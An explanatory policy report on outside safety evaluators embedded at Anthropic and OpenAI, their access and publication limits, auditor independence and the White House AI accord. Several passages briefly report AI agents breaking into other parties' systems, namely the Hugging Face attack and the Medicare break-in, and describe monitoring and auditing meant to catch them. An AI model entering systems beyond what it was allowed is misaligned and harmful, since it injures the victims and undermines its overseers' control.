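In September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with this access can see how a company trains and monitors its models, while most earlier outside testers received only a finished or nearly finished model.

Anthropic acted first, and by October 15 six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The announced terms vary a good deal.

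| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records and pre-approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
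| METR at OpenAI | Records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools to examine models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist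 for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still welcomes the work, because nobody forced the company to allow it. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer review in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. The review would give outsiders some of the evidence missing from the disputes over GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

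Access is useful only if the evaluators can analyze what they find. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones has a stake here because its parent company is suing OpenAI.

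Even a thorough test may reveal little about how a model will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that results are hard to apply outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of a team, according to Mother Jones. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to write a favourable report, even if nobody asks for one.

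Evaluators can be less independent when the developer pays them. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no part of the company and not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The nonprofits would then depend on donors, few of whom could pay for permanent teams at every developer.

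The best evidence on how much auditors' independence matters comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. Auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report that a factory met the legal limit when it didn't, and the factories then polluted less.

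The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether payment, selection or rechecking mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive its developer. Such a scheme would be harder to organise for AI because only a handful of groups can do the audits, and a random draw among three or four would leave each company with much the same auditors. A second team could still recheck part of the first team's work.

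Another option is a permanent body that charges every developer a fee and sends its own inspectors. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. Developers would still pay, but none could dismiss an inspector for an unwelcome report. Developers' combined influence over the body would remain a problem.

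Companies also influence what evaluators publish. Before Anthropic announced METR's terms, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

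Some evaluators publish criticism. In May 2026, before its staff moved into Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development. METR said that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was too small. The review shows that an invited reviewer can publicly disagree with a developer, but it does not show whether the developer changes its plans in response.

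Employees may be more cautious about speaking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of them said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. That matters because even an evaluator who can read every document needs someone to explain which ones are important.

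None of the announced terms lets an evaluator delay a release. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a warning and try to persuade management or the board.

### The White House accord

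The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* could give evaluators a regular way to report to company boards. Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on September 29. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. At OpenAI, a bad audit could reach directors able to act on it, because the Safety and Security Committee already has the power to halt a release.

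The accord is one page long and voluntary. It names no common auditor and sets no shared testing method, so a company could hire a friendly auditor for a narrow review and still say it had complied. In the accord's favour, the administration got six companies to agree without needing 60 votes in the Senate, and it covers Meta and Google, which made no promise like Altman's. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows for governments to turn its measures into law later.

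For two months the accord had no public timetable. On December 3, administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date too. OpenAI says its four evaluators support its commitments under the accord, so it has arguably met part of the December deadline already.

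Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency government group that Trump announced on October 4, is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about February 1.

Lawsuits under existing law may produce more information than the accord does. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state can ask a court to make the company hand over records, and no evaluator or accord signatory has that power.

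### Would any of them have sped up the Medicare warning?

Australia's government heard about the Medicare break-in 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the break-in and at least 29 to send a warning. A reform could have helped by shortening either delay.

| Reform | Part it could shorten | How |
|---|---|---|
| Technology office or more committee staff | Neither directly | Could help Congress write a better reporting law |
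| Later vesting for executives | Neither reliably | Might make executives care more about a later scandal |
| Audit every six months | Discovery | An audit happens to fall soon after the break-in |
| Embedded evaluators | Mainly notification | Someone sees the internal record and asks why the victim hasn't heard |
| White House accord | Discovery | Monitoring catches the agent |
| Legal deadline for warning victims | Notification | The company must send a notice within days of discovery |

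An audit every six months would probably not have found the break-in before OpenAI's own review did. If the break-in was equally likely at any point between two audits, there was only about a 30 per cent chance that the next audit would begin within 54 days. The auditor would then have had to find the right record among billions of runs, so the real chance of finding the break-in first was much lower.

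Embedded evaluators could have helped more once OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in. A team with access like METR's at Anthropic might have seen that record and pressed OpenAI to warn Australia. If OpenAI didn't act, the team could have published its criticism later. METR's narrower job at OpenAI would have covered the case only if the agent had been part of the training run under review, though METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour.

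The accord addresses the longer part of the delay, because it calls for companies to make sure that models don't enter other people's systems in unintended ways. OpenAI credited real-time monitoring with its later 48-hour warning to New South Wales, and the same speed in June would have shortened the delay by about 81 days. But the accord doesn't set a standard for the monitoring or require the company to tell the victim.

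A legal deadline is more certain but would have saved less time. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. A similar rule for warning the victims of AI break-ins would have got the notice to them about 26 days sooner, while a 15-day limit like California's would have saved about 14 days. Neither rule would shorten the time before discovery, and a company might investigate less eagerly if finding a problem triggered the deadline.

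Senator Mark Warner's July bill would create a voluntary system for reporting incidents, and Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory reporting and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. An American reporting law would help a foreign victim only if it also required the developer to warn the victim or the regulator to pass the warning on.
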